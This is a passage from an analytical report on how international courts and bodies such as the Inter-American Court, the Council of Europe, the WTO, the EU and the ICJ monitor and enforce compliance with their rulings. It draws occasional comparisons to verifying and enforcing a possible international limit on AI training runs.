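Hearings had little effect in countries with a weak civil society. The researchers counted civil society as strong if a country scored above 0.85 out of 1 on an index of freedom of association. They argue that independent groups supply information about what the state has done and hold officials to promises made in private. The index measures whether such groups and opposition parties can operate freely, not whether anyone followed a particular case, so it may also reflect other features of a healthy democracy, such as competitive elections.

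The effect also faded quickly, so the researchers treated it as lasting only for the year of the hearing. Officials may hurry to have something to report and then turn to other work. The court's record-keeping could also produce this pattern. The dates of compliance come from the court's own resolutions, and one reason it calls a hearing is to verify progress that a state has already reported. Some hearings may therefore have confirmed compliance rather than caused it. The researchers adjusted for whether the court had recorded progress in the same case during the previous two years, but this would miss progress that the court had yet to recognise.

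If the estimates are right, holding a hearing every year would roughly double the chance of full compliance within five years, from about 11% (1 − 0.976^5) to about 24% (1 − 0.947^5). This assumes a yearly chance of 2.4% without a hearing and 5.3% with one. A single hearing in the first year would raise the five-year chance only to about 14%.

The 24% figure assumes that a fifth hearing helps as much as the first. It might help less, because an order still open after four hearings is likely to be hard to enforce. The court would also need far more capacity to hold an annual hearing on every open order. Its hearings covered about 59 orders a year, while 1,131 were still open at the end of 2019, about nineteen times as many.

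### Action plans in Europe

In Europe, supervision starts with an action plan, in which the government tells the Committee of Ministers what it will do and when. The government has to send the plan within six months of a judgment becoming final, or send an action report instead if it thinks it has finished. A specialised department of the Council of Europe checks these documents and discusses them with the government.

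By default, a case is placed under standard supervision. The department handles most of the supervision, and the Committee acts mainly to close the case. Enhanced supervision is for cases that need urgent action for an individual, disputes between states, and major structural or complex problems. The department works more closely with the government on these cases, and the Committee can debate them at its quarterly human rights meetings and issue a decision on what the state still has to do.

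The Committee examines only a small share of open cases. According to the Council of Europe, it examined a record 151 cases or groups of cases in 2025, but more than 1,100 leading cases were open at the end of the year. The department had more frequent contact with governments and others, holding over 280 meetings and other events that year, up from 180 in 2024.

Rule 9 of the Committee's supervision rules lets people outside the government challenge its account in writing. Applicants can report on their own payment or treatment, and campaign groups and national human rights institutions can also comment on wider reforms. EIN, a network of such groups, lists 49 submissions for the Committee's June 2026 meeting in its *Overview of Rule 9 Submissions* (2026). They concerned 37 of the 65 leading cases on the agenda, so the Committee had no new submission of this kind to compare with the government's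 account in the other 28.

Victims have a weaker position in Strasbourg than in San José. At an Inter-American hearing, their lawyers can answer the government face to face, in front of judges from the court that gave the judgment. In Strasbourg, they send in documents, and government representatives discuss the case without them. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the Committee spends most of its time on the hardest cases. A plain comparison of closing times would therefore make its attention look useless or even harmful. The same problem made hearings look useless in a plain comparison.

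### Reporting without a court

Monitoring can have some effect even where there is no judgment to enforce. Each of the nine core United Nations human rights treaties has a committee of experts called a treaty body. States send it a report after joining the treaty and another every two to five years. A government delegation then travels to Geneva to discuss the report with the experts, who can only advise. Campaign groups often send "shadow reports" that give their own version.

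Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that repeated reporting was followed by improvements in women's rights and in protection from abuses such as torture, even though a government might be expected to flatter itself in such reports. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa summarise these findings and the explanations for them. Officials may come to accept the treaty's standards or learn how to meet them, and the review can give campaigners something to organise around and help to develop the law. The improvements came mainly through shadow reports, media attention and activity in the legislature.

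Creamer and Simmons call the evidence "reasonably strong", but governments that report conscientiously may have been improving anyway, and this is hard to rule out completely.

The gains from reporting built up over successive reviews, whereas the effect of a hearing faded. These results are compatible because the outcomes differ. A hearing concerns particular orders, and its effect was measured by whether the state completed them that year. A treaty review covers a whole field of policy, and a parliamentary debate after one report may lead to a new law several years later, after another report.

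### The International Court of Justice and its amended rule

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has no standing procedure for checking whether a state has carried out a final judgment. Sebutinde, the court's vice-president, discusses Article 94 of the UN Charter, which lets the winning side go to the Security Council but does not require the loser to report to anyone.

As a result, Webb had to piece together the record from newspapers, press releases and ministers' statements. Among final judgments from roughly the past decade, she counted five with full compliance, four with partial compliance and four with none. In a 2018 speech, the court's president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, had called compliance "nearly total". Some of the judgments on Webb's list came later, which explains part of the difference, but there is no official record to settle the rest.

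States can set up their own arrangements after a judgment. Peru and Chile each rejected parts of a 2014 judgment on their sea border but created a joint commission to work through the most sensitive points.

The court follows its provisional measures more closely, since the case is still in front of it. From 1978, Article 78 of its rules allowed it to ask the parties how they were carrying out these measures, but for a long time it rarely did so. In a case Iran brought against the United States, it asked for a report within 48 days, only a few months after the order. Najandimanesh and Bazzar describe this decision as innovative. In later cases the court asked for reports more often, and kept them confidential.

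An amended Article 78, in force since 2 February 2026, expressly states that the court may require reports by a deadline, which it was already doing. The court must now publish a report, or parts of it, as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views. If a party objects, the judges can decide to withhold it.

In January 2020, the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from genocide and to report regularly on what it was doing. On 12 January 2026, as hearings opened on whether Myanmar had committed genocide, the court released all twelve of Myanmar's reports, almost 1,600 pages, together with comments from The Gambia, which had brought the case. Neither side objected, so nobody yet knows whether the court will publish reports when a state does object. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) notes that under a similar rule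 about written arguments, the court has never published anything over a party's express objection. If it treats reports the same way, states with something to hide will be able to keep their reports secret by objecting.

*In the Public Eye* also notes that states have submitted every report the court has ordered, but since 2001 they have failed to comply with the substance of provisional measures in about half of cases. A government can therefore report on time without obeying the order.

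Publishing a state's reports may make it harder for the state to mislead, because journalists, campaigners and other governments can check them. But a government that expects the public to read its report may write it as propaganda or stop reporting. The new rule doesn't expressly give the other state a right to reply, although The Gambia was able to comment on Myanmar's reports.

A committee of judges can examine what the parties send in and recommend action to the full court. In August 2026 South Africa filed a dossier under this procedure, alleging that Israel had not complied with the measures the court ordered in the Gaza case, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to comply with ICJ orders*.

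A state's record of defiance can also affect the final judgment. The International Court of Justice normally presumes that a losing state will not repeat its breach, so it sees no need to order guarantees against repetition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) explains that, in earlier cases, the court in practice dropped this presumption only for states that had consistently violated its provisional measures. The court's judgment of 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* has a separate chapter on Myanmar's compliance with the 2020 measures.

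The judgment found that Myanmar had committed genocide. It requires the government to pay reparations, prosecute suspects and let those who fled return safely, according to PBS News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026). At the Inter-American Court, prosecutions are the orders that states complete least often. Myanmar had to report regularly to the ICJ during the nearly seven years between the 2020 order and the judgment, but that duty ran only until the final decision. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained shortly beforehand that the judgment would conclude the proceedings. Article 78 of the ICJ's rules covers only provisional measures, so the rules don't provide for reports on how Myanmar carries out the final judgment.

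### When the facts are in doubt and when they are not

Monitoring is most obviously useful when outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a state has complied. The cases before the Committee of Ministers in June 2026 included several about overcrowded prisons. A justice ministry can truthfully report that it has built new cells, but outsiders need inmate numbers or a visit to establish whether the prisons are still overcrowded.

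A state's own report is a poor source for such facts unless someone else can contradict it. In the Myanmar case, the judges considered how much weight to give the work of two UN investigative bodies that had gathered evidence without the government's cooperation. Outside observers can also confirm compliance. After the ICJ awarded the Aouzou Strip, a disputed border territory, to Chad in 1994, UN observers were present while Libya withdrew its troops. Reports of a continuing Libyan presence surfaced later. One explanation Webb cites is that the withdrawal had received so little international attention that Libya felt little pressure to keep to it.

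The hearings study does not show how much of the benefit comes from establishing facts. At an Inter-American hearing, the judges check the government's account, but in the same two hours they also help to remove obstacles and remind officials that they are being watched. The importance of civil society also has more than one possible explanation, since independent groups can both uncover what a ministry has failed to do and embarrass its officials into acting.

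A limit on AI training runs would depend heavily on fact-finding. Campaigners can visit a prison or count the families who have received compensation, but they could not easily tell what a data centre was computing, and a rival government might not know that it existed. Regular reports and hearings would add little unless the parties also had technical means of verification.

At other times everyone knows the facts, and monitors can only repeat the demand. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had detained Osman Kavala, a businessman and activist, without reasonable suspicion and to silence him. The Committee of Ministers discussed his case at every one of its human rights and ordinary meetings in 2025, and he was still in prison at the end of the year. Another meeting might embarrass Turkey a little more for refusing, but the Committee would learn nothing new from it about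 whether Turkey had complied.

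## Penalties, secured funds, retaliation and withdrawal

When a government openly refuses to comply, as Turkey has over Osman Kavala, asking it for another report achieves little. Other states can make refusal more expensive by taxing its exports, fining it or taking money already within their reach. They can also press it through international organisations. Most of these steps also do some harm to the states that take them, and a government that resents the pressure may leave the court.

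### Retaliation at the WTO

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), pressure to comply comes from the government that won the case. The loser has a "reasonable" period to comply, at most 15 months (Garrett and Smith 2002, *The Politics of WTO Dispute Settlement*). If it misses the deadline, the winner can ask the other members for permission to suspend trade benefits it owes the loser. This usually means raising tariffs on selected products, often so high that the trade stops. Under the system the WTO replaced in 1995, the losing government could veto such a request. Members can now refuse only by consensus, which would require the winner to oppose its own request.

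WTO rules limit retaliation to the trade harm that the offending measure causes, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. Suppose a barrier costs foreign exporters $100 million a year in sales, and the case and the time allowed for compliance take three years. By then the exporters have lost $300 million, but their government can block only $100 million of trade a year from then on. The losing government faces no penalty for the first three years, which Mexico once called the "fundamental problem" of the system.

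Retaliation also hurts people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Importers and shoppers in the winning country pay more for the taxed goods, and the exporters who lose sales may work in a different industry from the one the barrier protects.

*Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Davey, 2009) reports that governments complied with 83% of WTO rulings in the system's first ten years. But they did so on time in only about 60% of cases, and some of the changes achieved little. When a ruling concerned extra duties on cheap or subsidised imports, the losing government usually adjusted the duty instead of removing it, and about half the time the rate barely changed. Governments generally withdrew emergency tariffs by the deadline, but by then many had lasted for most of their planned term.

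Developing countries complied on time in more than 80% of cases, compared with 50% for a group of rich members that included the United States, the European Union and Japan. Many of the rich members' delays were in disputes with one another, so delay was common even where the winner was strong enough to retaliate. These may have been the most bitter disputes, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that a credible threat of retaliation ensures prompt compliance.

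The rate also depends on what the two sides agree to count as compliance. Garrett and Smith found that by February 2002, governments had formally complied in 26 of the 30 completed cases where an appeal ruling required a change. In a dispute over bananas, however, the United States and Ecuador let the EU delay full compliance until 2006, and the case left the WTO's agenda before the EU had complied. Other disputes never produced a ruling. For example, the EU suspended its complaint about an American law on trade with Cuba after the United States openly threatened to defy any decision against it.

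By early 2009, governments had retaliated in only four cases. In one, the United States and Canada raised tariffs because the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The ban was still in place almost nine years later, and the EU kept it in 2009 when it agreed to admit more untreated American beef. Davey thinks retaliation may have helped in the other three cases, though it would be hard to show that it was the main reason governments complied.

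Counting only actual retaliation misses the effect of threats. In 2003 the United States quickly removed its steel tariffs when the EU was about to retaliate, and the threat seems to have played a major part. As described earlier, the threat of retaliation also helped end Ontario's resistance over its renewable energy law.

Small countries can rarely make such threats. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and an arbitrator valued its losses at $21 million a year. Blocking that much American trade would have hurt the islands far more than the United States. Davey would like losing governments to offer compensation more often in such cases, as the United States once did when it paid for three years of non-compliance with a copyright ruling. But the loser has to agree to pay, and a rich government could pay instead of complying.

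### Retaliation without an appeals body

The 83% rate comes from a period when a losing government could not block the final ruling. Since the Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, a losing government has been able to block the ruling and avoid the penalty by appealing. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and they cannot authorise retaliation without an adopted ruling.

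The United States did this in 2026, when it appealed a panel ruling of 30 January against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act that rewarded the use of American-made components (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). Other governments have done the same. By April 2025, 32 panel rulings were under such appeals, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Appellate Body*.

In November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again declined, arguing that the appeal judges had created obligations that members never accepted. The WTO's meeting summary, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), also describes a substitute. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration, but only in disputes with other members that have joined the arrangement.

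At the same meeting, the United States gave a status report on a case about Japanese steel that it had lost in 2001. For more than twenty years it has been reporting on its failure to comply, with no apparent effect on the outcome.

### Fines in the European Union

The European Union can fine a member state without relying on another government to retaliate. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission can take a state that doesn't comply with a judgment back to the Court of Justice. The court can then impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty that lasts until the state complies, or both. It considers how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how much the state can afford.

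In December 2020 the court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by restricting access to asylum, unlawfully detaining applicants in transit zones and sending people back across the border without proper safeguards. Hungary closed the transit zones but kept much of the policy. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it failed to comply. By early December 2026 the total had reached about €1.1 billion.

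Hungary did not pay the lump sum, so the Commission deducted it from money the EU owed Hungary. It has collected the daily penalty the same way. Few international courts have anything similar. The Inter-American Court can order a government to pay, but no one controls a regular flow of money from which to deduct the payment.

Collecting the fine has been much easier than changing the policy. Viktor Orbán's government kept its asylum rules until it lost power in 2026. In July, his successor, Péter Magyar, asked the EU to return the money, arguing that other member states had since changed their approach to illegal migration, according to Money.pl's *Węgry nie chcą już płacić. Premier zwrócił się do UE* (2026).

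By September, Brussels and Budapest were considering whether Hungary could end the fine by letting two temporary laws lapse without softening its border policy. Experts doubted this would satisfy the court (Euronews, *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines*, 2026). In December a member of parliament from Magyar's party said in an interview that the fine could soon end, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026). After almost two and a half years, the fine had given a new government a reason to negotiate but had not yet produced compliance.

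Another financial dispute with Hungary ended sooner after the change of government. In October 2026 the EU lifted restrictions it had placed on Hungary's funding because of corruption (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The €4.2bn was almost four times the accumulated fines, so Hungary had more to gain by settling. Magyar had also campaigned against corruption, whereas he wanted to keep strict border controls. Both the larger sum and the government's own preferences favoured settling this dispute sooner, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

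A million euros a day would do little to deter a government that expected a decisive advantage from breaking a limit on AI training runs. A larger penalty might, but the EU can collect fines from Hungary only because it regularly sends Hungary money.

### Money set aside in advance

A court's awards are more likely to be paid if the money is already held somewhere the losing state cannot easily withhold it. The table compares two funds created for this purpose with the Hungarian fines and with awards investors have won against Spain.

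| | Source of the money | Could the state easily withhold it? | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Iranian assets held in a Security Account in the Netherlands | No, while the account held enough | More than $2.5 billion awarded to American claimants |
| United Nations Compensation Commission | A share of Iraq's oil export revenue | No, while the UN controlled the revenue | $52.4 billion paid |
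| EU fines on Hungary | EU payments due to Hungary | No | About €1.1 billion due by early December 2026 |
| Investment awards against Spain | Any Spanish state property that creditors can find and seize | Yes | Well over €1 billion awarded, most of it unpaid |

Iran and the United States agreed to the Security Account in January 1981, as part of the deal that freed American hostages in Tehran. The United States released Iranian assets it had frozen, and $1 billion of them went into the account. Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. When the tribunal ruled for an American company, the tribunal's president notified the bank, which paid from the account without needing Iran's approval for each payment.

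The arrangement still depended on Iran to refill the account. Iran stopped doing so in late 1992, and the tribunal held in 2000 that it was in breach. By then the tribunal had dealt with nearly all the private American claims, so the failure did less harm than it would have ten years earlier. The account secured only claims against Iran, and Iranian claimants who won had no matching American fund to draw on.

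Iraq had much less choice. After it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council created a commission to compensate the victims from a share of Iraq's oil export revenue. The council first set the share at up to 30%, then cut it to 25% in 2000 and 5% in 2003. About 1.5 million claims from individuals, companies, governments and international organisations succeeded. Iraq suspended payments between 2014 and 2018, during its war with Islamic State, but made the last one in January 2022, more than thirty years after the invasion. Much of the cost fell on Iraqis who had no say in the decision to invade.

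Few states would accept such terms voluntarily. Iran did so in exchange for the release of its assets, and Iraq had been defeated in war. Parties to an AI agreement could each pay a deposit when they joined, but they would have to agree to this before anyone knew who might break the agreement. A deposit can also guarantee only payment, not that a state will change a law or delete an AI model.

Creditors without a secured fund face a long search for assets. In the early 2010s Spain cut the subsidies it had promised to renewable energy producers, and foreign investors brought dozens of claims under an energy treaty. Many won awards under a World Bank convention that requires every member state to treat an award like a final judgment of its own courts. But the convention does not remove the usual protection for state property. An investor may persuade an American or Australian judge to recognise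 the award, then find that Spain's property in that country is mostly embassies and other assets that creditors cannot seize.

EU law also makes payment harder. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one €101 million award would be illegal state aid, so Spain can cite EU law as its reason for breaching the convention. Some investors have sold their awards to firms that specialise in pursuing such debts.

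### Political escalation

If no money is available, the court or the winning state can turn to a political body. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) points out that the Security Council has never enforced a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with a judgment against it.

The General Assembly of the Organization of American States has no veto, but it has done little to enforce the Inter-American Court's judgments. Of fifteen referrals to the organisation over non-compliance, one was effective. Governments that have not complied with judgments against them have little reason to press a neighbour to comply, and they may want its vote on something else.

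If two-thirds of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers agree, the committee can send a case back to the European Court of Human Rights and ask whether the state has failed to comply. The court cannot add a fine, so the procedure works mainly by isolating the government and reminding it that the committee can suspend or expel a member.

The committee first used the procedure in December 2017, over Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician whom Azerbaijan had imprisoned. An Azerbaijani court released him eight months later, before the European judges had ruled. The second case was Kavala's, which the committee referred in February 2022. A Turkish court sentenced him to life imprisonment that April. In July the European judges held that Turkey had failed to comply, but Turkey still did not release him. Two cases are too few to explain why the outcomes differed.

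Garay and colleagues suggest further steps for the UN, such as refusing to elect a defiant state's nominees to the ICJ. The General Assembly took stronger action in 1974, when it barred South Africa from taking part in its work because of apartheid. It readmitted the country in 1994, after apartheid had ended, so if the exclusion helped, it worked slowly.

### Letting every state enforce

A state injured by another's breach can take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. It might freeze the other government's funds or suspend an agreement that lets the other country's airlines land. Normally only the injured state has this right, and the right is of little use to a weak state that has won a case against a strong one.

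Garay and colleagues argue that every state should be able to take countermeasures when a government defies the ICJ. They are worried partly because compliance seems to be declining. By one count they cite, states fully complied with 80% of the court's decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from 1987 to 2004.

Their argument starts from the UN Charter's ban on using force to settle disputes. States can be expected to give up force only if they have a peaceful alternative, and the ICJ is the main court the Charter provides. A government that ignores the court weakens this alternative for everyone. It therefore owes all states a duty to comply, and any of them may respond to a breach. For readers who find this too broad, they offer a narrower version in which the duty is owed only to parties to the UN Charter and the court's statute. The difference is small, because nearly every state is a party.

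States have sometimes done this. Colombia stopped coal exports to Israel in 2024 and said it would resume them if Israel complied with the ICJ's order on Gaza. Colombian exporters lost a customer, and South Africa was still alleging non-compliance two years later. Western governments froze more than $300 billion of Russian central bank assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The law on such measures is unsettled. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission called countermeasures by states that had not been directly injured "embryonic" and "controversial".

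One objection is that the ICJ's statute makes a decision binding only on the parties to the case, and the UN Charter mentions no enforcer except the Security Council. Garay and colleagues reply that the statute specifies who must comply but not to whom they owe compliance, and that the Charter authorizes the council to act but doesn't rule out action by others. The US Supreme Court has read the Charter differently, calling the council the only remedy for non-compliance.

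Critics may also fear chaos if some 190 governments can each decide how to punish a violation. Countermeasures must be peaceful, reversible and proportionate, and their combined effect must be proportionate too. States would therefore need to coordinate their responses, which Garay and colleagues suggest they could do through the General Assembly. They also reason that states would have less room to judge their own disputes because they would have to wait for a ruling. Someone would still have to decide whether partial compliance was good enough.

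The need for proportion creates a harder problem. Garay and colleagues describe the harm that defiance does to the court as significant when they set out their case, but in answering the fear of chaos they call the injury to other states relatively mild and say it justifies only modest measures. Such measures are safer but less likely to move a government that has already decided to defy a court.

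Countermeasures also favor strong states, which can take them more easily than weak states and have less to fear from them. Garay and colleagues hope that weaker states will act together, and think imperfect enforcement is better than none. Their proposal also depends on the ICJ's special place in the UN system, and they do not extend it to other tribunals. States that wanted the same right under an AI agreement would probably have to send their disputes to the ICJ or write the right into the treaty.

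### Leaving the court

A government can also respond to pressure by withdrawing its consent, as Trinidad and Tobago did over the death penalty. In 1993 its highest court of appeal, the Privy Council in London, ruled in a Jamaican case that executing a prisoner after more than five years on death row would probably be inhuman. Complaints to the Inter-American human rights system used up much of that time, so in May 1998 Trinidad gave the required one year's notice that it was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights.

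Trinidad's withdrawal did not cancel its earlier obligations. In June 1999, days after the withdrawal took effect, Trinidad hanged Joey Ramiah, although the Inter-American Court had ordered it to keep him alive while his case was pending. The court still had jurisdiction because the case concerned events from before the withdrawal, and it ruled against Trinidad in 2002.

The court has also continued to rule on events in Venezuela that predate its withdrawal, but Venezuela has complied very little. In 1999, Peru tried to leave the court's jurisdiction with immediate effect while remaining a party to the convention. The judges rejected this, and after President Alberto Fujimori fell from power, a new government resumed cooperation in 2001. If Peru's exit had taken effect immediately, the new government would have had to accept the court's jurisdiction again instead of returning to a case already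 under way.

After invading Ukraine, Russia announced its withdrawal from the Council of Europe on 15 March 2022, and the organisation expelled it the next day. The European Convention on Human Rights continued to bind Russia for another six months, but in June its parliament passed a law against carrying out any judgment that became final after 15 March.

The Committee of Ministers still supervises the thousands of judgments that Russia has not carried out. In 2025, according to the Council of Europe, it examined two judgments on Russia's actions in Ukraine for the first time. It urged Russia to release prisoners and stop attacks on civilians, and invited member states to explore every possible means of having one of the judgments carried out. The committee has little left to threaten Russia with, because the Council of Europe has already expelled it, the most severe penalty available.

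## Security disputes and the conduct of great powers

Most of the evidence so far comes from human rights and trade cases, in which governments rarely have to give up anything they consider vital to their security. A dispute between rival states over advanced AI would be more like one over a border, an invasion or a weapons test. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears many such cases, and researchers disagree about how well states obey its rulings.

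### How often states obey the ICJ

Studies from the 2000s and early 2010s gave a favourable picture of compliance. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book, as quoted by Garay and colleagues, found only four cases in which states had openly and wilfully disregarded a final judgment. The cases concerned mines in the Corfu Channel, Iceland's fishing limits, American hostages in Tehran and US support for rebels in Nicaragua. Llamzon found substantial, if imperfect, compliance with almost all the court's decisions. Heather Jones's article *Why Comply?* (Peritz's dissertation has the same title) looked only at final judgments since the Nicaragua case and found no state that had flatly and persistently refused to carry one out.

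These conclusions are compatible with a fairly modest rate of full compliance. The fall from 80% to 60% that Garay and colleagues cite comes from Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004), which covers many of the same judgments as Llamzon. A state that delays compliance for ten years without openly refusing lowers the full-compliance rate but does not count as defiant.

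Compliance rates also depend on when compliance is measured. In 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon and told Nigeria to withdraw its officials, soldiers and police "expeditiously and without condition". Nigeria refused at first, so anyone counting in 2004 would have recorded a failure. It agreed to leave in 2006, after what Webb describes as intensive mediation involving the UN Secretary-General's office. A joint commission worked on marking the border, withdrawing the troops and helping the people affected.

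Webb's own count is more recent and less favourable. Of the 20 judgments she covered, five had full compliance, four had partial compliance, four had none, and five required nothing of either state. She does not explain how she classified the other two. The compliance rate therefore depends on which judgments are counted.

| Judgments counted | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
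| All 20 | 25% | 45% |
| 15, leaving out those that required nothing and treating the missing two as failures | 33% | 60% |
| 13 that required something and have a known result | 38% | 69% |
| 15, treating the missing two as full compliance | 47% | 73% |

The first row is too harsh because it counts judgments that require nothing, and no state can comply with those. The third row is probably the fairest, but it covers only 13 judgments, so reclassifying one would change the rate by almost eight percentage points.

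Several of Webb's classifications could reasonably be different. She counts Uganda as fully compliant because it had paid the first of its five instalments to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She puts Chile and Bolivia's river dispute in the same group because both governments said they accepted the judgment. But Paulson reports that the ICJ's registrar has warned that such declarations may not match what states do.

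It is also uncertain whether some of the cases counted as failures belong there. In March 2023 the court told the United States to compensate Iran over frozen assets and left the two governments to agree on a sum. Webb records no compliance because nobody had reported any talks by that October, only seven months later. After the court ruled against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme in 2014, Japan replaced it with a new one. Webb calls this non-compliance, though Japan could answer that it complied because the judgment concerned only the old programme. Even on that view, the judgment had little effect on the whaling.

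### Orders to stop while the case continues

The record is worse for provisional measures, the court's interim orders. Schulte considered it "far from satisfactory" in 2004. In a 2023 survey on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Matei Alexianu put compliance at around 50% and falling. His figure covers orders since 2001, when the court held in *LaGrand* that they are binding. The percentage is rough because one order usually contains several measures and a state may obey only some of them.

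The court also issues these orders far more often than it used to. Garay and colleagues report ten in its first fifty years and eight in the year to July 2024. Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, links 15 of 26 recent orders to the Security Council's paralysis or lack of interest. The ICJ is therefore receiving disputes that diplomacy has failed to contain, which could lower compliance even if governments respect the court as much as before.

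States do obey some interim orders. In 2017 the court told Pakistan not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a military court had convicted of spying, while the case was pending. Pakistan complied. The order only required it to wait, and it could still hope to win the case.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ICJ issued a much more demanding order, telling Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia could not take the decision into account because it had not consented. But Russia is a party to the Genocide Convention, and the court relied on that treaty's disputes clause. The judges did not ask Russia for progress reports. Gapsa (2022) found this surprising and suggested that they may have expected Russia to disobey.

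Nearly two years later, the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over core parts of Ukraine's claim. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend operations probably lapsed then. If so, Russia disobeyed a binding order for nearly two years, until it lapsed. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman had predicted that Russia would one day have to comply in full to rejoin the "family of civilised nations". That may still happen, but it would be much too late, because the order was meant to prevent harm during the case.

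The first order to Israel, in January 2024, required less. South Africa had asked the court to stop the military campaign in Gaza, but the judges told Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, punish incitement, let in humanitarian aid, preserve evidence and report back within a month. According to Just Security's *Between Rhetoric and Effects*, both sides were pleased with something in the order. The wording also allowed them to disagree about what it required, and Beamguard notes that observers were soon asking which military or administrative steps Israel had to take.

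The court's orders became more specific as the war went on. It issued a second order in March, and in May a third that required Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the judges had banned the whole offensive or only operations that might destroy the Palestinian population there. Garay and colleagues conclude that Israel complied with none of the three orders, while Israel maintains that its conduct of the war has been lawful.

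An order can still affect governments that are not parties to the case. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the January order prompted other states to reconsider their relations with Israel, and mentions that President Joe Biden had begun to call the operation "over the top". But the death toll was also rising, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the order.

Pressure of this kind did not help the 120,000 ethnic Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh. In February 2023 the ICJ told Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road that linked the region to Armenia. *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023) reported 43 days later that the blockade had not changed. In September Azerbaijan took the region by force and almost all the Armenians fled, which no final judgment can easily undo.

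### Why a continuing military action is the hardest test

By the time a court orders a government to stop fighting, the government has already accepted the deaths, the expense and the foreign condemnation, so the ruling gives it little more reason to stop. A government that has told its citizens the war is necessary would also find it hard to justify ending it because of a court order.

A state ordered to halt an offensive cannot comply gradually. Cameroon still got Bakassi even though Nigeria took four years to agree to leave, but a state that takes four years to halt an offensive may already have achieved its aims.

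Interim orders are also easier to reject than final judgments. Judges issue them after a short hearing, often while the facts are still in dispute, and without deciding who is right. Beamguard points out that this is in tension with the principle of consent, since states agree to be bound by a judgment that follows a full examination of the evidence. A government can truthfully say that the court has not found that it broke the law. The later ruling on jurisdiction in Ukraine's case will make that argument easier for the next government to use.

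Stopping first may also be dangerous. The ICJ could give orders to Israel but not to Hamas, which is not a state, and no court can protect a government that halts its army while its enemy fights on. A government ordered to suspend an AI training run would be in a similar position if it believed its rivals were continuing theirs.

The judges seem to know how difficult these orders are. O'Dell, in *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza*, counted 49 earlier cases in which a state had asked for provisional measures. The court granted at least one measure in 27 of them (55%), but in only nine of the 24 where the request involved stopping some form of military action (38%).

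This gap also depends on how requests are counted. Ten of the refusals came from one dispute in 1999, when Yugoslavia asked the court to stop ten NATO members from bombing it. Counting those ten as one request raises the rate to nine out of 15 (60%) for military cases and 27 out of 40 (68%) for all cases. The court still looks more cautious about military action, but only slightly.

### What great powers did when they lost

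The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any attempt to enforce an ICJ judgment against them, so their conduct is the best guide to how a powerful state behaves when it has little to fear. The table covers nine well-known decisions against four of them. Two came from special arbitration tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and one from the permanent tribunal that the convention created.

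| Decision | What the judges required | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Tests*, interim order, 1973 | France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand | Tested in the atmosphere in 1973 and 1974, then stopped |
| *Nicaragua*, 1986 | The United States to stop supporting the rebels and pay reparations | Rejected the judgment and never paid |
| *LaGrand*, interim order, 1999 | The United States to do all it could to delay a German prisoner's execution | Arizona executed him |
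| *Avena*, 2004 | The United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans | The president tried to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could not compel the states |
| *Hoshinmaru*, 2007 | Russia to release a Japanese fishing boat in return for a bond | Released it |
| *South China Sea*, 2016 | China to respect the Philippines' rights in its waters | Rejected the award, but sometimes let Filipinos fish |
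| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2017 | Russia to pay the Netherlands €5.4 million | Settled in 2019 |
| Sanctions on Iran, interim order, 2018 | The United States to exempt humanitarian goods and civil aviation safety | Kept its sanctions policy |
| Invasion of Ukraine, interim order, 2022 | Russia to suspend military operations | Continued the war |

The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case after the ICJ ruled in 1984 that it could hear it. The United States did not accept the court's 1986 judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaraguans later voted out the government that had sued, and the dispute ended in 1991 when the new government dropped the claim for compensation. It is therefore unknown whether the United States would eventually have paid.

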